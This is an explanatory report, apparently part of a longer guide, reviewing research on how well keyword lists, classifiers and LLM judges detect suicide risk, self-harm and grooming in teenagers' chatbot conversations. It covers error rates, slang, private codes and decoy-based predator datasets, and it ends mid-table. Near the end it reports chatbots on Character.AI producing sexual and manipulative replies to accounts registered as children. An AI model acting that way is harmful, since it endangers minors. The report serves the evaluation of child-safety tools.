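A detailed rubric probably helps. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and an LLM judge use the same scoring guide to rate how safely a chatbot had replied in 90 simulated conversations. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But rating the safety of replies is easier to do consistently than picking out the one user in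 a hundred who is at risk.

### The Ash audit

The best evidence from real conversations comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot.

Ash has two separate protections. The chatbot is trained to respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm with crisis resources, such as the 988 helpline. A safety classifier also screens the user's messages. An embedding model flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower LLM then checks those flags. If the LLM confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, whatever the chatbot has said.

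The researchers ran a separate LLM judge four times on every session to find what the classifier had missed. Psychologists then read the sessions that only the judge had flagged. In September 2025, one flag in four runs was enough for review. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

| | September | December | Total |
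|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, and the chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Among the sessions that the judge flagged, the classifier's sensitivity was at most 456 / (456 + 80), or about 85%. This is an upper limit because the psychologists did not read the 456 sessions that the classifier caught. If only half of those were genuine, the sensitivity would be 74%.

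A random sample suggests that the share of cases the classifier caught may be even lower. Clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 sessions without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6, a base rate of 1%. That would mean about 200 cases in the whole audit. If 80 of those got past the classifier, it caught at most 120, or 60%. Because six cases are very few, the true base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.2%. Even at 2.2%, the classifier would have caught only about 82%.

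The judge did better on the 600 sessions. It flagged all 6 cases and 5 of the 594 others, for a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 54.5%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so it could miss almost half of cases. Still, its precision at a base rate of 1% was far higher than the roughly 8% that the teenagers' lexicon in the previous section achieved for earnest, current suicidal thoughts. The comparison is loose because one study counted whole sessions and the other counted single phone entries.

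The judge also had advantages that a live monitor might not have. It read each session from beginning to end, along with summaries of the user's earlier sessions, and judged it four times. The four runs often disagreed, and 318 of the 576 sessions flagged in September were flagged in only one or two of them. Requiring three flags raised the share of sessions that the psychologists confirmed, from 16% of those they read in September to 51% in December.

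The judge's instructions were also fairly restrictive. It had to distinguish wanting to escape a situation from wanting to stop existing, and past thoughts from present ones. It was not supposed to flag statements such as "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" when they expressed distress about circumstances, or urges to self-harm that the user was resisting and had ways of coping with. That may suit a therapy app, where such statements are common and an unnecessary crisis message can damage trust. But many parents would want to know about both, and a judge that followed these instructions perfectly would flag neither.

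In 77 of the 80 sessions that the classifier missed, the chatbot gave the user crisis resources. In one conversation it understood a private code that the classifier had not recognised. The other three sessions all concerned self-harm rather than suicide. Stamatis and colleagues therefore report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. This is a reasonable measure of whether Ash's users were offered help, but a poor measure of detection by an outside monitor. The 80 missed sessions are more relevant there, because if a parent's app misses a disclosure, the parent gets no alert, however well the chatbot replied.

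### Grading severity

A parent who gets an alert will want to know whether to talk to their child this evening or call an ambulance now. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested whether software can tell different levels of risk apart. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch into four levels: no sign of personal risk, passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress, active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method, and a past or imminent attempt. The researchers then compared several kinds of software on the same posts.

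They scored the results mainly with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. A monitor with a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 10% has an F1 of 0.18, while the plain average is 0.50. The "macro F1" in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, so each level counts equally however few posts it has. The "high-risk F1" measures only how well the software separated the two upper levels from the two lower ones.

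| | Macro F1 | High-risk F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word frequencies, trained on these posts | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| Embeddings from MentalBERT, trained on these posts | 0.487 | 0.818 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a clinical prompt | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to reason step by step | 0.435 | 0.710 |

The API scored 0.860, but a program that called every post high risk would have scored 0.79, because about 65% of the posts were in the upper two levels. A simple model based on word frequencies did as well as the API.

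The API graded severity poorly because it rated too many posts as attempts. With the better of two scoring methods, it put 69 of the 123 posts about active thoughts and 21 of the 54 about passive thoughts in the top level. Alerts based on those grades would often warn parents of an emergency when there wasn't one. The errors may be partly due to the researchers' thresholds, which they set by hand because the API has no severity levels of its own.

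The short clinical prompt defined the four levels and gave an example of each, such as a worried message about a suicidal friend for the lowest. It raised macro F1 to 0.562, clearly better than the API, but still put many posts at the wrong level. Every method did worst on passive thoughts, with no F1 above 0.33. Bigger models did not help. Claude Fable 5, which is much more expensive than Haiku, scored 0.520.

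It isn't certain that the clinical definitions caused the improvement. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts, a co-author, also wrote the definitions and the prompt, although he did so before labelling anything. Two other psychiatrists checked 20 of the posts and never differed from him by more than one level, which is reassuring but covers only a small part of the collection. The researchers also didn't test the same models with a prompt that left the levels undefined, so the gain could have come from the definitions or from using a general language model instead of a moderation service.

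The study can't show how many false alarms any of this software would raise in daily use. Every post came from a forum about suicide, and even posts at the lowest level mentioned it in some way. None of the software was tested on everyday messages, such as complaints about homework or arguments about a football match, which make up most of what a monitor reads. A product could score very well on these posts and still flag hundreds of ordinary messages a week.

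A smaller test in the same paper did include some ordinary text. Of its 405 single sentences, all written by a clinician, 180 had nothing to do with suicide, such as "My shoes are tied." The API's high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, below the 0.50 that a program would get by flagging everything. The language models with the clinical prompt scored between 0.84 and 0.93. Short, clean sentences are easier to classify than real messages, but both the API and the language models had that advantage.

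The better method is cheap enough to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $1.05 per 1,000 posts and took roughly half a second per post. For a teenager who sends 1,000 messages a month, the monthly cost would be about a dollar if the model read each message alone. Rereading the whole conversation after every message would cost several times more.

### Tests on young people's conversations

None of these studies was designed around teenagers talking to a general chatbot, and few tests of monitoring software have been. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, but it grades the chatbots' replies and doesn't report an error rate for monitoring software.

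Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring software in *YouthSafe*. They collected 344 real conversations that 15 people aged 13 to 21 had with services such as ChatGPT and Character.ai, and split them into exchanges of one message and one reply. They added thousands of exchanges written by language models. They then trained their own classifier, also called YouthSafe, on most of the collection and compared it with existing products on the remaining 2,921 exchanges.

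| | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 4.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8.1% | 92.6% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 23.0% | 69.7% |
| WildGuard | 35.0% | 90.9% |
| Aegis | 44.7% | 86.3% |
| Aegis, given the researchers' definitions | 66.3% | 83.5% |
| YouthSafe | 88.7% | 88.0% |

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, cites a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky interactions. That figure matches the result for Aegis when it received the researchers' definitions, and it excludes YouthSafe itself. Aegis improved considerably with those definitions, which supports the idea that telling a model what to look for helps. Llama Guard 3 hardly changed, so providing definitions doesn't help every model.

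The 4.6% for OpenAI's API covers dozens of kinds of risk, including bad advice, invasion of privacy and excessive reliance on a chatbot. The API was never meant to find most of these, so the figure does not mean that it misses 95% of suicidal messages. In the category that covers self-harm, grooming and mental health, OpenAI's API, Perspective and Llama Guard 3 each missed more than 84% of the risky exchanges, while Aegis missed 25% and YouthSafe 12%. But this category is also broad. One of its examples is a young person telling a fictional character that bullies used to call them annoying, and few parents would expect an alert about that.

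YouthSafe also had an advantage over the other products because it was trained on the same kinds of exchange that the test used. About three-quarters of the test exchanges were synthetic, and a classifier can learn patterns in the writing of the language model that produced them. The test presented each exchange without the earlier conversation, so it could not measure whether any product would detect a risk that built up gradually.

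YouthSafe's precision of 88% would be much lower in ordinary use, because 63% of the exchanges in the test were risky. Based on the published figures, it flagged about 224 of the 1,069 safe exchanges, a false positive rate of 21%. If only 1% of exchanges were risky and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 4%. The real conversations in the collection averaged nearly 12 exchanges each. More than 90% of entirely safe conversations of that length would set off at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because many of the safe exchanges in the test came from conversations written to contain a risk, and everyday chat should be easier to classify. Role-play may be an exception, since Yu and colleagues found that YouthSafe flagged a young person's playful conversation with a horror-film killer as a real threat of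 violence.

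## Paraphrase, slang and coded language

Much of what a keyword monitor misses would be clear to a human reader. Teenagers may speak indirectly without trying to hide anything, or use slang that all their classmates understand. Some misspell or replace words because they expect a platform to remove the post. Occasionally, a teenager invents a private code that makes no sense without an explanation.

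The table gives a rough idea of how well each kind of monitor copes.

| | Keyword list | Classifier reading single messages | LLM judge reading the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect or passive wording | Catches only phrases that somebody has listed | Often catches it, if its training data had similar examples | Often catches it, but this depends heavily on the model and its instructions |
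| Youth slang | Catches listed terms, along with their harmless uses | Catches terms that were common in its training data | Can use context, or a glossary in its instructions |
| Wording changed to avoid moderation | Catches only listed variants | Catches some, from the rest of the sentence | Probably catches more, from the rest of the conversation |
| Private code | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if it can read the explanation |

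### Indirect wording from people who hide nothing

Passive ideation is hard to capture in a keyword list because a teenager who wishes not to exist may have no method or plan to name. Children who are being hurt by someone else are often indirect too. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, draw on decades of child-protection research showing that children tend to disclose harm in pieces, during conversations about other things. They may ask whether something is normal, or disclose it and then take it back. In one example, a girl doing homework about volcanoes says that her arm has been sore since the night before and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over mistakes. A list of suicide and self-harm terms would not match anything she says, even though she isn't trying to evade detection.

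A model might understand that message and still have no category for it. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories from 17 sets of safety definitions and found 144 clear enough to classify. Most described what a chatbot must not say, and none covered a user's report that another person was harming them. This gap is easiest to fix in an LLM judge, because its developer can add the missing category to the instructions.

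Egal and Taskin also sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. Only one of the other 24 replies scored as well, and no reply asked the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. These tests measured chatbots' replies, and a chatbot might detect harm without asking about it, so the results don't give a miss rate for monitors.

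The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes a "critical gap" in language models' ability to recognise passive suicidal thoughts. Hanson writes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that pilot studies show models respond well to explicit statements but inconsistently to passive or ambiguous ones. In one example, a model treated "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

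The forum doesn't name the pilot, but it is probably the one Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026) describe in *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 short clinical descriptions, 20 each for distress without suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts without a plan, and imminent risk. Their abstract reports one failure to recognise implicit suicidal thoughts, in an ambiguous case. If that case was one of the 20 describing suicidal thoughts without a plan, the miss rate for that group was 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. The model is also no longer current. The failure is worth knowing about, but it is weak evidence of a general gap.

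The Reddit study by Song and colleagues gives better evidence that indirect wording is harder for a small classifier to detect. BERT missed about 3% of the mostly explicit suicidal posts and 12% of the posts that a language model had written to hint at suicide. The results for LLM judges were erratic. With the expert prompt, GPT-5 missed almost half of the hints, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini missed only 6%. A buyer can't assume that a newer model will be better at detecting hints.

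Song and colleagues also combined the two methods. BERT classified the short posts it was confident about, and the rest went to a second stage, in which GPT models voted under three prompts. The combined system caught more than 99% of the hints. But the posts containing those hints were long, averaging about 420 tokens (words or parts of words), and all of them went to the second stage. Messages to a chatbot are often a single line, and if BERT confidently misclassified a short hint, that message would never reach the GPT models.

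The words a developer searches for also matter. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) had ten language models use 80 adolescents' private Instagram messages to predict their answers to eight questionnaires. The software searched for relevant messages using either the formal wording of the questions or phrases closer to how people write to friends. The everyday phrases raised the share of exactly correct predictions on all eight questionnaires, but by only 3.2 percentage points on average. The gain was 3.6 points on the questionnaire about discussing mental health, suicidal thoughts and self-harm online.

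The models sometimes found the right messages but misjudged how the adolescent felt. They often treated a friend's supportive message as a sign that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise. A monitor could likewise mistake a chatbot's consistently kind replies for a sign that a teenager feels supported.

Mental health practitioners disagree about indirect messages too. For *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 10,000 indirect expressions of distress drawn mostly from Singapore, six practitioners labelled the same 30 messages for the writer's apparent intent, the purpose of the message and the best kinds of response. Average agreement was 0.55 between clinicians and 0.51 between peer-support workers, measured as the number of labels two people both chose divided by the number that either chose. Some of that disagreement was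 about how to respond and not about risk, but a precise miss rate for indirect messages still depends on whose labels the tester uses.

Experts who reviewed the labels for Tan and colleagues stressed the value of asking a question when a single message is unclear. A chatbot can ask one, although the five models in the study did so in only 60% to 83% of the cases that called for it, according to automated graders. A third-party monitor can't ask the teenager anything, so it has to send an alert or wait for the next message.

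### Slang that adults and models don't know

Young people's slang causes both misses and false alarms. *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested whether people and AI models knew what 100 expressions used by children born since 2010 meant, could tell how context changed the meaning, and could recognise a safety risk. Mehta was a student about to enter ninth grade, and 24 of her friends helped to collect the expressions. 404 Media reported the scores in *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*.

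| | Meaning | Context | Safety risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Children | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 scored about the same as the parents. All the adults and models were much better at identifying meaning than risk, so a glossary alone probably wouldn't close the gap. "Let him cook" can be encouragement or mockery, and a definition that gives both meanings doesn't show which one applies in a particular message.

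The study was about disguised harassment and manipulation, not self-harm, and the children may have had an advantage if the expressions came from their own circle. The models are also old, and current ones have had time to learn these phrases. But a model cannot learn expressions that appear after its training ends, and 404 Media suggests that a model trained on the latest slang could be out of date within six months.

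Even if newer models score better, a parent who understands the risk in only a third of such expressions may still dismiss a correct alert that quotes one. Moderators with similar scores would mislabel many training examples, and a classifier would learn their mistakes. A vendor would get better labels by having teenagers explain the slang and clinicians judge the risk.

Information about the speaker may also help. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GLM-4 showed more promise at detecting language young people consider toxic when they were given details such as age, gender and where a remark came from. A parents' app could easily give an LLM judge the child's age, but a keyword list can't take it into account.

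Abbreviations are a particular problem because they are short and often have several meanings. In the Ash audit, users received no crisis resources in three sessions. One of these ended with an ambiguous abbreviation for self-harm, and a longer conversation might have made its meaning clear.

### Spelling changed because of moderation

The best-known evidence that people change their wording to avoid moderation is a decade old and comes from Instagram. After Instagram restricted tags that people used to promote eating disorders, users altered the spellings. A study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech found that posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger eating-disorder community, according to the university's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

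That comparison can't establish the full headline's claim that banning words "makes it worse", because the people who bothered to follow a new spelling may have been more unwell to begin with. Whatever the cause, a monitor that searched only for the standard spellings would have missed the posts with the most talk of suicide and self-harm.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts from people who shared content promoting eating disorders and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time. A keyword list made soon after the restrictions would have covered less and less of what people wrote.

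Approximate matching can help a keyword list catch misspellings. The software counts how many letters it would have to add, remove or replace to turn one word into another, and accepts a match if the number is small. This works acceptably for long words but not for short ones, because "die" is one letter away from "did", "due" and "lie". It also doesn't help when someone uses a completely different word instead.

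A classifier or LLM judge can use the rest of the sentence to interpret a disguised word. In the Chinese Telegram study, GPT-5 did almost as well with every suicide-related word masked, which suggests that a judge could often infer what a disguised word meant. But that test used excerpts from groups about suicide, where the topic was easy to guess. A conversation about school would give a model less context for interpreting a single altered word.

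A word that began as a way around moderation can become the normal word among teenagers, who may then use it with a chatbot out of habit. A vendor that treated every such word as an attempt to hide something would misjudge many teenagers.

### The private code in the Ash audit

One user of Ash described a code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours indicated how close the user was to acting. The user later wrote only in this code. Stamatis and colleagues report that the safety classifier did not respond to those messages because they did not explicitly mention self-harm or suicide. The conversational model, which had the earlier explanation in its context, interpreted the messages correctly and gave the user crisis resources.

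The software needed to connect the new message with the earlier explanation of the code. More training on other people's messages would not have solved this, because the code was unique to one person. Putting the symbols on a keyword list in advance would have flagged every harmless use of a shape or colour.

An LLM judge can understand a private code that a teenager explains during a conversation if it reads the whole conversation. It will fail if the teenager explained the code in an earlier conversation that the judge can't see, or before the parent installed the monitor. Summaries of past conversations give the judge less text to process, but they work only if they keep the definition. A monitor that stores enough history to understand private codes must also store much of what a teenager has said in confidence, which is a real loss of privacy to handle what may be a rare case.

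### How many teenagers are evading anything

Stamatis and colleagues don't report how many users had private codes, or how many of the 80 sessions the classifier missed involved indirect wording, slang or an abbreviation. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often teenagers deliberately disguise what they tell a chatbot.

The phone study by Bloom and colleagues, though in a different setting, gives a rough upper limit on how often deliberate disguise causes a keyword list to miss risk. The list missed about 14% of the suicide-related entries that staff found, or roughly 105 entries. Those misses include ordinary misspellings and indirect wording, so deliberate disguise must account for less than 14% of the entries that staff could recognise. Staff would not have recognised a good private code, and the researchers had partly tuned the list on these teenagers' own language.

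Most teenagers in distress probably aren't trying to evade detection. Even Ash's user explained the code to the chatbot. But the Instagram research is a reason not to dismiss evasion, because it may be more common among the people at greatest risk. A teenager who knows that a parent receives alerts also has a motive for evasion that the participants in a research study mostly lacked.

For most families, indirect wording is likely to be a larger problem than altered spellings. A vendor that focuses on spellings may do little for a child who says openly that something is wrong but uses words that aren't on the keyword list.

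### Other languages and dialects

A monitor built for standard English may miss risk when a teenager uses expressions it doesn't recognize, or it may flag far too much. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested language models on calls in Levantine Arabic. Several versions labelled all or nearly all of the test material as at-risk. Their sensitivity was 97% to 100%, but only about 51% to 53% of their decisions were correct, roughly what a program would score by flagging everything.

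Translating the calls into English could preserve performance and let a service use existing English models, although the researchers say this needs testing on other data. Translation isn't a safe general answer, however. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated 100 crisis descriptions into 29 languages. People rated urgency consistently across languages, but language models sometimes rated the same scenario anywhere from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. These were general emergencies, not mental-health conversations, but a monitor that grades severity could plausibly have the same fault.

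Error rates can also vary by dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared tweets in African American Vernacular English with tweets in General American English. For the tweets with the strongest dialect features, it relied on labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in African American Vernacular English as in General American English. The models' predictions also followed profanity more closely than those annotators' judgments did. This gap may not carry over to detecting suicide risk. Still, a monitor that also looks for threats or aggression could send more false alarms to Black families, and an overall false positive rate would hide that difference.

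Many teenagers mix languages within a message. Egal and Taskin point out that children who speak Arabic may switch between a dialect and English or type Arabic in Latin letters, and that such mixing can itself make classifiers less accurate. A vendor's claim to support a language is therefore weak evidence that its monitor can handle the way teenagers type.

### Keeping a list up to date

Adding a term to a keyword list produces more false flags if the term also has harmless uses. Suppose the owner of the invented monitor described earlier, which had 80 correct flags out of 575, adds a slang term. The monitor now catches 5 of the 20 risky messages it had missed, but it also flags 200 more harmless messages.

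| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risky messages caught | 80 | 85 |
| Total flags | 575 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 85% |
| Precision | 13.9% | 10.9% |

Only 5 of the 205 new flags are correct, or about 2.4%. This percentage is a better guide to whether to add a term than the seemingly modest fall in precision. Requiring a second word nearby, as Bloom and colleagues did with "pill", would remove some of the false alarms and probably some of the 5 correct flags.

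Teenagers' vocabulary also keeps changing after a keyword list is updated. A term can acquire a harmless meaning, or teenagers can stop using it in the risky sense while the list still flags it. Someone has to remove old entries as well as add new ones, and deciding which to remove is hard without recent labelled messages.

Parents complain to vendors about false alarms, but not about risky messages that were never flagged. A vendor that relied on complaints would tend to narrow its keyword list over time and would not see the extra misses. To find them, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged messages, as the clinicians did in the Ash audit, but this raises privacy problems for teenagers.

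Classifiers and LLM judges also need new labelled examples or a revised glossary as the vocabulary changes. Even a system that understands indirect language better has to trade missed risks against false alarms. Egal and Taskin note that children routinely say things like "my dad yelled at me", and that a classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures of abuse would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints.

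## Detecting grooming and sexual exploitation

A keyword list may catch teenagers who talk about suicide, because many of them eventually use a word like "die". Grooming usually provides far fewer words for a list to match. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes how it usually unfolds online. The adult exchanges personal details with the child and builds trust, then introduces sexual topics, isolates the child from other people and tries to arrange a meeting. Some adults ask for images instead. The chats can last weeks or months, and the first phase looks much like any new friendship.

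A classmate could ask "How old are you?" or "Are your parents home?", or say "You're easier to talk to than people my age". A lexicon that includes these phrases would flag many harmless friendships, but leaving them out might mean no alert until the chat turned openly sexual. Even then, Vogt and colleagues note, it is hard to tell grooming from a consensual conversation between two teenagers or two adults. The evidence is a combination of signs, such as an age difference, questions about the child's parents, attempts to separate the child from friends, and sexual acts presented as normal. A trigger that checks one message at a time can't detect a combination spread across several messages.

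### Phrase lists and rules

*Learning to Identify Internet Sexual Predation* (McGhee, Bayzick and colleagues, 2011) describes ChatCoder 2, an early program that used phrases and rules to label individual lines of chat logs. The main labels were exchange of personal information, grooming, and approach, meaning an attempt to meet. For example, a rule might label a line as personal information if "your" appears near a word for a relative. The rules reached 68% accuracy, and two kinds of machine learning did not significantly improve on them.

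That figure measures how often the program labeled a line correctly, which is not a detection rate. The project's resulting collection holds 497 chats with predators and no harmless ones, so the figure doesn't show how often the rules would have flagged two friends talking about their families.

The labels are also open to question. The team took them from a theory of how predators lure children face to face. After coding more than 500 chat logs, the researchers found that the theory did not explain or predict what online predators wrote, according to the project's grant summary on Grantome. Later detectors were still trained on those labels.

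Word lists for grooming, like those for self-harm, raise false alarms and miss real cases. *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022) cites earlier research in which vocabulary-based methods produced many false positives for some grooming behaviours and missed others.

### Finding the predator in a finished chat

A 2012 contest run by PAN, a series of scientific events on digital text forensics, set a more realistic task. Software had to pick out the predators among all the users in a collection of chats, then find the lines that best showed the predatory behaviour. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) lists 16 teams. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, which describes the University of Antwerp's entry, reports that only 142 of 97,671 users, or 0.15%, were predators.

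PAN ranked the teams with two variants of the F1 score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

When β is 0.5, precision counts for more than sensitivity, which suits a task where a false alarm means wrongly accusing somebody of a crime. Sensitivity counts for much more than precision when β is 3. The best team at identifying predators had an F0.5 of 0.935, which requires precision of at least 92% and sensitivity of at least 74%. Its software first sorted the chats into suspicious and harmless, then worked out which participant was the predator. ChatCoder's developers scored 0.395, and five teams scored below 0.2.

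The scores for finding the incriminating lines were far lower. The best F3 was 0.476, and ChatCoder's developers came second with 0.417. Software that identifies a predator but can't find those lines is of limited use to a parent, who has to judge from the alert whether it is correct.

The contest was also easier than monitoring in one important way, because the software could read the whole collection before deciding, while a monitor has to decide during the chat.

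### Warning before the chat is over

Vogt and colleagues built detectors for that harder task. After each new message, a BERT model classified the latest 50 messages as grooming or not. The detector raised a warning once about half of the model's last ten classifications were grooming, so a single odd exchange would not trigger it. The researchers tested three versions.

| | Precision | Sensitivity | Median messages before a warning |
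|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-large | 88% | 89% | 54 |
| BERT-base | 82% | 96% | 18 |
| MobileBERT, designed for phones | 69% | 95% | 44 |

The complete grooming chats averaged about 2,000 messages, so a warning after 18 came very early. But the researchers measured precision on short chat segments, about 11% of which came from grooming conversations. Their figures imply that BERT-base flagged about 2.6% of the harmless segments.

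A retest shows how much the high base rate had helped. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, ran the same kind of detector on 11,733 harmless segments and only 69 complete grooming chats, a base rate of 0.6%. BERT-base caught all 69 with a false positive rate of about 2%, but only 21.5% of the items it flagged were grooming.

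They then applied a stricter standard, counting a warning as correct only if it came at a message labelled as grooming or approach. BERT-base's precision fell to 4.7%. Their own detector, SCoRL, did much better. After each message, it either stops and warns or keeps reading. In training, it received a larger reward for an earlier correct warning, a larger penalty for an earlier wrong one, and a full point for reading a harmless chat to the end without warning. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

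| | BERT-base | SCoRL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warnings at a risky message | 15 | 59 |
| Warnings in a grooming chat at a message not labelled risky | 54 | 9 |
| Warnings in harmless chats | 252 | 56 |
| Grooming chats with no warning | 0 | 1 |

A parent might reasonably count the warnings in the second row as successes, since the child really was talking to a predator. SCoRL's precision would then be 55%. But 54 warnings at messages with no apparent risk are a bad sign. Nearly half of BERT-base's warnings in grooming chats came at lines that the labellers considered unrelated to grooming, and another 29% came during exchanges of personal information. The detector may have been responding to something about those chats other than the grooming.

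Even SCoRL's false positive rate of about 0.5% per segment could add up over a long chat. The harmless segments averaged 36 messages, so two friends who exchange 2,000 messages produce the equivalent of more than 50 segments. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%. Nobody could test this directly because the collection has no complete harmless chats.

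### Decoys and strangers

Nearly all of these results are based on grooming chats from one source, the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms until 2019. These decoys may not write like children, and they change how the adult behaves. Vogt and colleagues cite linguistic research suggesting that these chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion found in real cases. A detector trained on them may therefore do worst when a predator is threatening a child.

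The harmless chats contain few close relationships because they came from internet chat channels and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. A detector trained on few examples of affection between people who know each other may learn to treat affection as a sign of grooming. Vogt and colleagues show two flagged excerpts from grooming chats that, in their view, could just as well have come from an ordinary couple. The harmless chats do include cybersex between consenting adults, which makes the test harder in one respect. The collection also has no emojis and dates from 2012 or earlier.

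The two kinds of chat came from different sites, so a model could score well partly by learning to tell the sites apart. That would explain why BERT-base raised so many warnings at harmless lines, although the published tests can't confirm it.

Real victims' chats are very hard to obtain. In many countries it is illegal to possess chat logs with sexual content involving children. Vogt and colleagues knew of only one study that used real grooming chats. Its messages came from a children's game, MovieStarPlanet, and other researchers can't get them. Companies such as Microsoft have far more data, but Vogt and colleagues knew of no published error rates for the companies' systems.

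Newer language models still have this problem. According to *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025), recent preventive detectors are trained mainly on chats from sting operations, even though real victims, decoys and police officers write differently. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) tested models on chats with all three groups. The models failed to flag cases where the predator used indirect or coded language, as a careful predator would.

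Vogt and colleagues did not consider their own detectors ready for use. They were especially worried about apps that alert parents, because a frightened parent might call the police about an innocent person without checking first. They recommended telling parents plainly that such a system raises false alarms and misses real grooming.

### Tests on young people's own messages

Researchers can avoid using decoys by asking young people for their messages. For *Sliding into My DMs*, researchers collected 15,547 private Instagram conversations from 150 people aged 13 to 21, and built detectors around the sexual conversations that participants said had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. These conversations are much closer to what a monitor of teenagers' chats would see. Participants can also answer questions that an outsider could only guess at, such as whether a flirtatious message was welcome.

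Teenagers' own labels would leave out some of the worst cases. Grooming works by making a child trust the adult, and a child who still trusts the adult may not report feeling unsafe. Someone trained to recognise grooming therefore also needs to read the conversations that teenagers label.

In a related study of young people's Instagram messages, metadata such as conversation length predicted risk better than the words did. The words were more useful for identifying the type of risk. Metadata may be less helpful with AI companions, because their regular users normally have long and frequent conversations.

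*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) is the largest recent test of LLM judges. Kaushik and Hasan collected about 2 million public chat messages from the game and grouped them into blocks of 50 lines. They labelled 2,000 blocks by hand and used them to compare four language models. The best model had a precision of about 32% and a sensitivity of about 71%. It flagged 7,254 of the 38,856 blocks in the full collection. If its precision held, roughly 4,900 of those flags were false.

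These figures cover bullying, violence and self-harm as well as grooming, so they don't show the error rates for grooming alone. The task was also unusually hard because Roblox's filter had already masked parts of the messages and several players were often talking at once. But the messages came from ordinary young players rather than decoys, and the results were much worse than those from the 2012 collection. A company that reports precision above 80% for grooming should have to say which kind of data it used.

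### Chatbots that sexualise conversations with minors

In all of these studies, the danger came from another person. An AI companion may produce the sexual or manipulative messages itself, and a monitor that reads only the teenager's side would miss most of those messages.

The best-known test is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. It tested Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbots with their own personalities and publish them for others. At the time, the platform accepted users aged 13 and over and did not verify ages.

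Adult researchers created five fictional children aged 12 to 15, each with an account registered to a minor. For each child, they chose ten chatbots that had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each chatbot for 15 minutes and stated the child's age in the first five minutes. They dropped the chatbots that gave only perfunctory replies and had longer conversations with the remaining 26. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies.

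| Kind of harm | Replies |
|---|---:|
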